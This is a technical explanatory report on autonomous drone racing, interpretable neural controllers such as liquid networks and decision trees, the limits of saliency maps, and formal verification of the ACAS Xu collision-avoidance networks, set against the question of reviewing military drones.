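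TU Delft's drone won the knockout tournament against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. *Science Robotics* published the research in October 2026, according to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026). A recognition network found the gates in each image. Conventional code compared them with the map, and a Kalman filter combined the result with motion sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and motion. A second network, with three layers of 64 units, turned this estimate directly into motor commands 500 times a second. The onboard computer was from the Jetson Orin line, which investigators also found in the Russian Molniyas.

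The drone never had to outrun a champion who completed the course, which makes its win less clear-cut. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, but the results list no time for the human in either heat, and no time for either side in the final. The drone was still the faster racer, since the humans who finished the other semi-final and the runner-up heat took between 19.14 and 20.74 seconds.

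The Delft team brought several controllers, some fast and some cautious. The most reliable completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4 percent), and most of the five failures came from hardware or development problems. At the 95 percent confidence level used in the rule of three, that record shows only that the controller's failure rate is below about 23 percent. A faster controller, which won the time trial for AI teams, completed five of its seven flights.

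Both of the drone's crashes began when vibration and acceleration in hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit. The position estimate drifted, and the controller steered accurately towards the wrong place instead of the gate. The team added a programmed check to detect impossible readings and replace them with predictions from the drone's physics. The next three flights succeeded, but three successes only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 63 percent.

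The simulator did not predict this. Bahnam and colleagues found that it predicted real lap times well but real crash rates poorly, because it did not model the vision system's errors. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to replace expensive test flights with cheap simulated ones.

### Lighting and other drones

Researchers have tried for years to make drone vision robust to lighting. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) trained a network on simulated images with random lighting, viewpoints, backgrounds and gate designs, and it flew better in conditions it had not seen in training. The Delft team altered its training images in similar ways. But lighting still caused problems at A2RL's second championship in January 2026. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that a drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, flew the fastest autonomous lap,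 at 12.03 seconds. It then lost a best-of-nine final to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim by five heats to four, when it clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said afterwards that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that air from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the drone loses control. The team trains with disturbances, but "you only discover the problems after the flight", Al Shehhi said in Dajani (2026), *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. When four autonomous drones took off together at the same event, two clipped gates almost at once, another spiralled off course, and one finished. At the April 2025 event, Delft's winning drone flew into another team's drone while overtaking it, because its software could not detect other aircraft.

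In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced four identical copies of a controller in simulation. The controller had trained alone and was excellent individually. Because the copies were identical, they all took the same ideal line and had an 85 percent probability of colliding at the first gate.

Training the drones together does not fully prevent collisions. Four controllers that learned side by side settled on compatible racing lines and almost never collided. But when each controller raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 percent of the race on average. The controllers had adapted to their particular partners and had not learned to avoid other drones in general.

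The most successful method trained each controller against a varied pool of opponents, including its own earlier versions and controllers trained in other ways. It halved the number of collisions and added only 0.03 seconds to the average lap. In real races with four of these drones, each completed about 91 percent of the distance on average. In simulated races with eight, twice the number in training, the average was 56 percent. In five real one-on-one races against Schaepper, the drone always finished. Schaepper completed 53 percent of the distance on average and often crashed while trying to catch up. The sample is small, though, and each drone received its rivals' exact positions from tracking cameras in the hall.

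### Why a small change can be enough

A learned controller can beat a world champion and still crash because of one extra gate. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a figure-eight track, then added a gate on the path it already flew. The controller did not need to change anything, but it passed through the new gate, became unstable and crashed.

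A controller trained on one track flies through the same gates in the same order millions of times. Once it flies well, almost all its practice follows one narrow path, and training corrects its weights only for situations on that path. Elsewhere, its output is whatever those weights happen to produce. The next gate's position also indicates how far round the lap the drone is, so the network can succeed by linking each point on the lap to a fixed manoeuvre. Adding a gate produces a combination of inputs that was absent from training. In another test, a controller turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because its training track had required that turn. Human pilots, including novices, can usually finish an unfamiliar track on the first attempt.

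The Zurich researchers then trained one controller on thousands of generated tracks, replacing each track when the controller stopped improving on it. On tracks that no controller had seen, it succeeded 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for the previous best method and 0.0 percent for controllers trained on a single track. It also completed all four real-world tracks the team built. It was about 15 percent slower than single-track controllers were on the tracks they had trained on.

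This is strong evidence that varied training can teach a controller something closer to a skill than a memorised path, but the controller is still far from reliable. At 69.8 percent, a drone that met five new layouts in a row would get through all of them about one time in six, if the results were independent. The kind of variety also matters. When the team placed gates completely at random, without ensuring a smooth path through them, the controller's score fell by half. Training with one kind of variety also does not prepare a controller for another. The controller in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) trained with randomly placed obstacles and learned to avoid them, but failed on new track layouts. Green and colleagues have not established how their own controller copes with moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of track.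 Some researchers hope that a differently designed network would need less variety in training to cope with new surroundings.

### What a race leaves out

The AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the arms company Anduril, comes somewhat closer to unknown terrain. Every team flies the same drone, and nobody knows beforehand exactly where the gates will be. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes the semi-final in California, where a team from Kazakhstan flew its drone at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time, flew through it slowly, and reached the final. Speed on a known course was a poor guide to success on an unknown one. But the Czech drone still needed gates to look for, and Swift and the Delft drone used gates of known size and position to correct their estimates of where they were, while a battlefield has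 no such markers.

In a race, opponents get in the way, but nobody tries to bring a drone down, jam its sensors or rearrange the course to confuse it. The drones in Zurich and Abu Dhabi crashed without such interference, so drones facing an enemy would probably crash more often. Bahnam and colleagues say that such fast flight immediately suggests military uses, and Kaufmann and colleagues withheld Swift's full source code to guard against misuse.

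Engineers adapting racing methods to weapons would find the measure of success harder to replace than the gates. Reinforcement learning works well for racing because the simulator can always calculate the distance to the next gate. Training a weapon's decisions in the same way would require a simulator that could identify which attacks were permissible, and a formula that weighed harm to bystanders against the success of the mission. Engineers would have to give that harm a numerical value, just as the Delft team set a crash equal to ten metres of progress. Training would then favour accepting the harm whenever the expected gain was larger, and only a separate override could stop the drone from acting on it.

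## Controllers that people can read: small neural networks, decision trees and explanations

The networks that flew the racing drones were tiny by modern standards, but nobody could state the rules they followed. Even the Delft drone's controller had more than 8,000 weights. Researchers at MIT and in Vienna have tried to build controllers with so few units and connections that a person can follow what each unit does. Their best-known design, the neural circuit policy, belongs to a family called liquid neural networks. In 2020, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), described the design as one that people can understand, unlike the usual "black box".

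If that is right, an inspector could look for faults in a weapon's controller before anyone flew it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Boeing funded part of the research. The researchers claimed that people can read these networks and that the networks cope well with unfamiliar surroundings, but the evidence for the two claims is very different.

### A network with 19 neurons

Unlike an ordinary unit, a liquid neuron keeps a value, *x*, from one moment to the next. It rises and falls a little like the water level in a leaking tank. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, give the equation. For a single neuron it is:

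rate of change of *x* = −(1/τ + *f*) × *x* + *f* × *A*

Training sets τ (a time in seconds) and *A* (a level), which then stay fixed. The neuron continually recalculates *f* from its inputs. While *f* is constant, *x* approaches *fA* / (1/τ + *f*), the level at which the right-hand side is zero. The response time is 1 / (1/τ + *f*).

Suppose τ is 1 second and *A* is 1. With no input, *f* is 0 and the neuron's value decays towards 0 with a response time of 1 second. With a strong input that makes *f* equal to 4, the value moves towards 0.8 with a response time of 0.2 seconds. A strong input therefore changes both the value the neuron approaches and how fast it gets there, and the word "liquid" refers to this varying speed. As long as *f* is not negative, a value between 0 and *A* stays in that range, so it cannot grow without limit during a long drive.

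A neural circuit policy connects such neurons sparsely, in four layers loosely modelled on the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, a doctoral thesis by Hasani (2020), describes the procedure. Sensory neurons receive the inputs, interneurons combine them, command neurons also feed into one another, and motor neurons produce the output. A program connects each neuron to a few randomly chosen neurons in the next layer and makes each connection excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. It also adds inputs to any neurons left without them. Training then sets the strengths of the connections. Because no engineer assigns a meaning to any connection, people still have to study the network afterwards to understand it, though the sparse wiring makes this easier.

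In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used the design to steer a car with a controller of 19 neurons and 253 connections. Conventional vision layers turned each camera image into 32 numbers, which the controller turned into a steering command. For the road tests, the team recorded about 94 minutes of human driving on a private track and trained several networks to imitate it. Each network then steered a Toyota Prius at about 16 kilometres an hour for five laps with clean camera images and two laps at each of three levels of artificial noise. Whenever the car left the road, a person took over and recorded a crash.

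On recorded driving from the Boston area, the small network was about as accurate as a much larger LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a standard type. Their average squared errors were 3.22 and 3.17, a difference too small to matter given a spread of nearly 4 between test sets. On the real track, the small network left the road least often as the noise increased, while the LSTM drove badly when the picture was disturbed. As with the Delft team's simulator, scores from earlier tests did not predict crashes.

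### What the researchers traced

Ramin Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The evidence for this is mainly pictures and statistics. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity on a map of the track, showing which neurons are active on left-hand bends. They found that a single combined pattern accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the neurons' activity. They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network. These highlighted the road's horizon for the small network and the roadside for a purely image-based network.

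Nobody can do this with a network of millions of weights. But a neuron that is active on left-hand bends does not necessarily cause the car to turn left. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the neuron's value and watch the steering. This takes little work with 19 neurons, which may be the design's best feature for an inspector.

The bigger difficulty is that the readable 19-neuron controller has only 1,065 trainable parameters, about 1.3 percent of the total. The vision layers that feed it have the other 79,420. An inspector who traces a wrong turn back through the controller reaches 32 unlabeled numbers from the vision layers. One might respond to the edge of the road and another to shadows, but the inspector would have to find that out by experiment, as with any other image network.

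### Flights to a camping chair

The 2023 drone study tested whether liquid networks work in new surroundings. A human pilot flew a quadcopter towards five objects in a wood, in summer, autumn and winter, and six kinds of network learned to imitate the pilot. The team varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the recorded images, and more than doubled the training data by zooming in on still pictures to simulate an approach. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. To succeed, it had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds.

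One of the six was a neural circuit policy, and another was a newer liquid design called CfC (closed-form continuous-time). The neuron equation has no simple solution when the inputs keep changing, so a computer must solve it in small steps, six for every camera frame in the driving study. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues replaced these steps with a direct formula. The formula mixes the outputs of two small networks, and a third network determines how the mixture changes over time.

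Each network made 40 flights in each of four places. The figures are success rates, from Chahine and colleagues:

| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio with other chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Neural circuit policy (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
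| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the patio test, with 40 flights, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 52 to 80 percent for CfC and 16 to 43 percent for the LSTM, so luck during the flights is unlikely to explain the gap. CfC had trained from about 10 metres, but it also reached the chair from 20 metres in nine of ten attempts, while the LSTM failed every time.

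Chahine and colleagues nevertheless overstate their results when they write that "this level of robustness in decision-making is exclusive to liquid networks". On the lawn, the neural circuit policy succeeded 23 times and the LSTM 25 times. The team also selected one final model of each type for the flights, so the table compares six particular sets of weights. Retraining the same designs from different random starting weights could change their ranking.

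They attribute the good results to liquid networks capturing the true cause and effect of a task. They show mathematically that the neuron equation belongs to a class called dynamic causal models, provided that *f* satisfies certain conditions. This result concerns only the form of the equation. It does not guarantee that a trained network will respond to the chair rather than to something that usually stands near it, just as a recognition network can learn to detect paving instead of trucks. Only the flights provide evidence about what the network learned, and they suggest that CfC mostly learned to respond to the chair.

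The drone was only partly readable, because the network sent speeds and turning rates to the manufacturer's flight controller, which ran the rotors and which the researchers describe as a "black box". The drone succeeded in two-thirds of the patio trials, which is impressive next to the alternatives, but it failed in the rest even though the chair was stationary and nobody was trying to hide it.

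### Robust and readable are different things

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried to measure which of these networks is easiest to read. They recorded each neuron's activity while a network balanced a pendulum, controlled a simulated robot or steered a simulated car. For each neuron they fitted a small set of rules in terms that people use, such as "the car is right of the lane centre and pointing left". A neuron counts as more interpretable if a few short rules describe it and those rules don't also describe another neuron.

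The neural circuit policy did best overall. In the driving task it scored 0.39 on the measure that best matched the simplicity of the rules, while the other five networks scored between 0.14 and 0.20. CfC was near the bottom on that measure, and its neurons needed the most rules, an average of 5.5 compared with 4.1 for the neural circuit policy. So the network that coped best with the patio belongs to a type that did poorly on readability. The comparison is loose, because one study used a drone and the other a car, and the CfC networks may have been wired differently. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a robust network is also readable.

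The measurements are also indirect, because Wang and colleagues took them from earlier research on how quickly people understand sets of rules and did not ask people to read these networks. They acknowledge that the rules describe single moments and use only quantities that a person chose beforehand. If a neuron responds to something nobody listed, the method will not find it.

In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) measured the interpretability of newer liquid designs differently, again with a simulated car. They calculated how closely each neuron's activity follows the steering output, on a scale from 0 to 1. In winter scenes their preferred design averaged 0.77, while most of the others scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. This is a doubtful measure of interpretability, because a neuron that copied the steering command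 would score 1 without explaining why the car turned.

Recent drone research has mostly used liquid networks to get good performance from a small program. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained them in a photorealistic simulation of an indoor space, then used them to fly drones outdoors from target to target. *LNN-Fly* (2026) uses them to avoid obstacles when the timing of the drone's signals is off.

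*LiquidMPPI* (Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan, November 2026) uses a liquid network only to predict how a drone would move. The controller quickly simulates many possible commands and favours those that score well on a written formula. With an eight-unit network, it followed all five test paths on a real drone, and its position error on one wavy path was about 19 percent lower than with an LSTM. This arrangement may be the most useful for an inspector, who can read the drone's objective in the formula and compare the network's predictions with where the drone actually went.

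### Copying a network into a tree

Another approach leaves the large network unchanged and copies its behaviour into a form that people can read, usually a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the standard method, called VIPER.

Take a drone that should hover at 10 metres. It knows its height and vertical speed, and it can either raise or lower its thrust. VIPER starts with a network that already does this well and that can estimate the total future reward of each action. The procedure then runs as follows:

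1. Let the network fly and record the situations it meets.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose.
3. Give each situation a weight, equal to the estimated reward of the network's choice minus that of the worst action.
4. Draw a training set in which heavily weighted situations appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
5. Let the tree fly, have the network label the new situations, add them to the collection, and fit another tree.
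6. After several rounds, keep the tree that flies best.

The weights are larger where a mistake would lose more reward. Suppose the drone hovers at 9.9 metres, and the network estimates a reward of 50 for raising thrust and 49 for lowering it. The weight is the difference, 1. At a height of 1 metre, falling at 3 metres per second, the estimates might be 40 and −10, so the weight is 50. A small tree cannot copy every decision the network makes, and the weights make it fit the near-crash before the ten-centimetre error. Step 5 matters because the tree's small errors take the drone to places the network never visited. Without labels from those places, the errors would build up.

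The result might be this tree:

- Is the drone falling faster than 2 metres per second? If yes, raise thrust.
- If no, is it below 10 metres? If yes, raise thrust. If no, lower thrust.

An engineer can find a fault in a decision tree by reading it, without flying the drone. Suppose the tree raises thrust whenever the drone is below 10 metres and not falling. A drone at 9.9 metres and climbing fast meets both conditions, so the tree raises thrust and the drone overshoots. The engineer can then add a check on climbing speed. With a neural network, someone would have had to come across that combination of height and speed in a test.

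A decision tree can only give as many different commands as it has end points, so the drone in the example will bob up and down around 10 metres, whereas a network could hold it steady. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem in a classic exercise, balancing a pole on a cart. The network keeps the pole upright, but the tree lets it swing within a limit and keeps switching the direction of its push. Adding questions makes the control smoother but the tree harder to read. A tree with five questions in a row can have 32 end points, and one with ten can have 1,024, though tracing any single decision still takes at most ten questions.

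Bastani and colleagues' tree for the video game Pong matched the network's perfect score, but it had hundreds of nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such trees are explainable only in a weak sense, because a computer can list the rules behind any one action but a person cannot work through the tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees also do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a simpler copying method does about as well as VIPER when the tree has to stay small. Its own method trains the tree directly, so nothing is lost in copying a network.

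Some decision trees end in short formulas, such as "thrust in proportion to the height error", instead of fixed commands. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses trees of this kind, in which each question tests one input. During training, the answers are numbers between 0 and 1, because the training method requires small changes in the weights to have small effects. After training, the answers become yes or no. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers controllers written as equations, short programs and state machines, which switch between a few simple behaviours when stated conditions hold.

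Engineers already write equations for drones by hand, and training can now find them too. But these methods have had their clearest successes with a few meaningful inputs, such as height and speed. The survey's usual example is again the pole on the cart, which has four inputs. A camera image has hundreds of thousands, and a decision tree that tested single pixels would work badly and be unreadable.

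### Explanations after the fact

For image networks, most people fall back on post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of what an opaque network did. Saliency maps are the most common kind. One problem with them is that they look convincing, which can lead people to trust them too much.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made a saliency map for an image using a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer and made the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that showed what the trained network had learned should change completely. Maps from some methods did, but those from others, including the popular guided backpropagation, hardly changed and looked much like the output of a program that only finds edges. A reader who sees the outline of a truck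 highlighted may therefore be seeing the truck's edges rather than what the network used to reach its decision.

The liquid-network studies used a method called VisualBackProp. According to Hasani's thesis, it multiplies together the outputs of the vision layers, starting with the last, to produce a map the size of the image. The controller plays no part in this calculation. Replacing all 1,065 parameters of the 19-neuron controller with random numbers would make the car drive off the road, but the map for any given image would be exactly the same. The maps can still reveal something about the vision layers, which were trained together with the controller, but they cannot show what the controller does with the input it receives.

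In some of the drone flights, for example, the LSTM's saliency map correctly highlighted the chair, but the drone flew away from it or selected another object. An inspector who approved the drone based on the map would have been wrong. Networks also got credit in the studies if their maps stayed similar when noise was added to the picture, but a map that never changed would pass that test perfectly.

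The largest effort to make explanations useful to soldiers was the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built explanations for image analysis and for autonomous machines, and tested them on users. In their 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues report that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations helped people do the job when the task was hard enough to need them, and especially when the AI was wrong. But the effort of reading them could also make people perform worse, which is a serious concern for a drone operator with a few seconds to decide.

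### The case for readable weapons

People who want interpretable control in weapons usually point first to faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the one that made the racing controller crash after its makers added one gate. If the controller had been readable, an engineer might have noticed that it depended on a familiar sequence of gates, which no number of tests on the original track would have revealed.

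A readable controller would also help investigators after an accident. If it were a decision tree and its inputs had been logged, they could retrace the decision question by question and find the branch that went wrong.

Lawyers also benefit from controllers they can read. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. A reviewer can compare a written rule with the law directly, but has to infer a network's behaviour from tests that someone else designed. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel adds that commanders have to judge whether a weapon suits a particular place and time. He treats understanding and predictability as separate qualities, and argues that how much of each is needed depends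 on the task and the person, so a maintenance engineer and a commander need different explanations.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument against relying on post-hoc explanations in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. Rudin also shows a picture of a husky with two nearly identical saliency maps, one explaining the label "husky" and the other the label "flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

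Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Rudin's case is strongest when each input already means something, such as a patient's age or a drone's height, so it may well be right for flight control. It is much weaker for images. Nobody has produced a decision tree that competes with a neural network at finding a truck in a drone picture, though Rudin mentions readable networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples.

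### The replies

One reply is that a weapon should be judged by how often it errs, which people learn by testing its controller rather than reading it. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials and experience showed that it worked. If a drone with a readable controller hits the wrong object twice as often as one with an opaque controller, the readability does not help the people nearby. Formal verification, like testing, does not require a controller that people can read.

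This reply is strong when the tests resemble the conditions of use. Drug trials come close to that, because patients' bodies do not deliberately adapt to defeat a drug, as an enemy would to defeat a drone. Reading a controller can reveal how it would behave in conditions that no test included, but it gives no error rate for the conditions that matter, so an army needs both test results and a controller it can read.

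A readable policy still depends on opaque vision, and this objection is harder to answer. A weapon might have the clear rule "if there is a person beside the target, do not attack". If its recognition network misses one person in twenty, the rule will fail in one of every twenty cases where a person is beside the target, and reading the rule will not reveal the problem. The 2025 tree with formulas at its end points has the same weakness, because a separate program extracts its named inputs from the image. Most drones already act on written rules, and liquid controllers and trees do not replace the recognition networks that those rules rely on.

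Explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should, even when the explanations are true. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its whole formula and others could not. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not make better use of its advice. They were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, possibly because the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself. An operator already inclined to accept a machine's recommendations could likewise miss a drone's mistake about a target.

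That experiment suggests a better test of interpretability than those in the liquid-network studies. One group of reviewers would examine the controller, another would see only its test results, and both would predict what it will do in situations it has not met. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the controller is not interpretable in a way that helps a weapons inspector, even if it has very few neurons.

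For functions with a few meaningful inputs, such as turning back at a boundary or calling off an attack when the position estimate is poor, a readable rule has few drawbacks and requiring one would be reasonable. Applying the same requirement to the whole weapon would rule out learned recognition, unless regulators accepted saliency maps as proof of compliance. In that case they would approve weapons whose decisions nobody understood, because the maps only seem to explain them.

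## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network that steers aircraft

Formal verification works on opaque networks as well as readable ones, and researchers developed many of its methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes near, ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft which way to turn. This civilian system is easier to verify than a weapon because its inputs are a few meaningful numbers instead of camera images, and everyone agrees on what a collision is.

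### Why a table became 45 networks

The original system is a lookup table rather than a neural network. Its designers divided encounters between two aircraft into millions of situations and calculated a score for every possible manoeuvre in each one. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that a thinned-out version still holds 600 million numbers and needs over 2 gigabytes. An ordinary computer can store that easily, but certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive. The team therefore wanted a version that would run on existing hardware, which meant less than about 120 megabytes.

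Even decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different action from the lookup table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network of only 2.4 megabytes matched the table well. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out the jumps between neighbouring entries.

To make the calculation faster, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones. The system picks one based on its own previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The chosen network has 300 units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second,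 and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers can check every entry in a table, but a neural network also gives advice for all the inputs between those entries. Engineers tested earlier collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If that many independent encounters produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about two in a million, but the system could still give dangerous advice for a small range of inputs.

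### One property in symbols

One property that researchers have verified is that if the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols:

for every (ρ, θ, ψ, *v*₁, *v*₂) in *B*: *s*(clear) > min[*s*(weak left), *s*(weak right), *s*(strong left), *s*(strong right)]

Here ρ is the distance, θ the intruder's direction, ψ its heading, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the two speeds. The box *B* sets a lowest and a highest value for each input, with θ close to zero. The *s* values are the network's scores. The network chooses the advice with the lowest score, so it cannot choose "clear of conflict" if some other advice always scores lower.

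*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that most properties of this kind have the form "for every *x*, if *P*(*x*) then *Q*(*f*(*x*))", where *P* describes the inputs, *f* is the network, and *Q* describes acceptable outputs. A verifier searches for an input that satisfies *P* but whose output does not satisfy *Q*. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

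### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny controller slows a drone down when it strays from its path. The input *x* is the distance to the right of the path in metres, from −10 to 10, with negative numbers meaning left. The network has two units:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

speed = 12 − *a* − *b*

The property to prove is that the speed is never negative.

The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network. If *x* is between −10 and 10, then *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 10. The speed is therefore between 12 − 10 − 10 = −8 and 12. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the impossible case where *a* and *b* are both 10, which would put the drone 10 metres to the right and 10 metres to the left of its path at the same time.

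Splitting the range at zero solves the problem:

- If *x* ≥ 0, then *a* = *x* and *b* = 0, so the speed is 12 − *x*, which is at least 2.
- If *x* ≤ 0, then *a* = 0 and *b* = −*x*, so the speed is 12 + *x*, which is also at least 2.

The two cases cover every input, so the speed never falls below 2. No finite number of test flights could show that for every value of *x*.

Units of this type are called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each one either passes its sum through or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which of these each unit does, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

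### How Reluplex searched

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that avoids most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations whose unknowns have upper and lower limits. The program treats the sum going into each unit and the value coming out as two separate unknowns. It lets these be inconsistent at first, then corrects them one unit at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after five corrections have failed to last.

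Each split also narrows the possible values of the other units, often enough that they don't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10 percent of the units. When a case leads to a contradiction, the program discards it and goes back, sometimes undoing several splits at once.

They tested ten properties. These are some of the results, with the total computing time for each property:

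| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | Held on the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Held on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
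| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Failed on 35 of 36 networks | 23 hours |
| Large height difference, previous advice "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed on the one network tested | 11 hours |
| Large height difference: never advise a strong turn | No answer on the one network tested | – |

The failure on a single network was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network contradicted the lookup table. This confirmed a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 other failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn after the intruder is far away. The property was a poor description of what the designers wanted, which can happen even with only five well-understood inputs.

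Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates. They added checks to keep the error small, but these do not guarantee that every proof is correct.

### Faster tools and their limits

Most leading tools now use linear bound propagation, which bounds each unit with straight lines that depend on the input, rather than with a fixed lowest and highest value. In the drone example, *a* is at most (*x* + 10)/2 and *b* is at most (10 − *x*)/2. When these bounds are added, *x* cancels out, so the total is at most 10. This proves that the speed is at least 2 without splitting the problem into cases. In larger networks the lines fit less tightly, so the tools also split units or input ranges, and they use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

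Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, including those that Reluplex could not answer. The time limit was 116 seconds per question, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered many of them in about two seconds. Some of the improvement over Reluplex comes from faster hardware.

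The number of weights alone no longer determines whether a network's properties can be proved. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But it answered only 61.5 percent of the questions about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, even though the researchers had shrunk them to two or three layers. These small transformers classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The winner answered 63.3 percent of the questions about a set of image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, but chosen to include hard cases.

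Another tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. That score is hard to trust, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these questions, had filtered out most pictures with counterexamples, and a tool that always answered "holds" would have scored the same. The tool that reported the 200 proofs also gave ten wrong answers in other categories. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for traffic-sign networks, mostly because the networks violated them. The winner found counterexamples to 36.

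The range of inputs in these image questions is also very small. In the vision-transformer questions, each pixel can change by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale, which a person would not notice. In another category, a robot's camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools answered 99 of those 100 questions, but a drone's camera moves much further between two frames.

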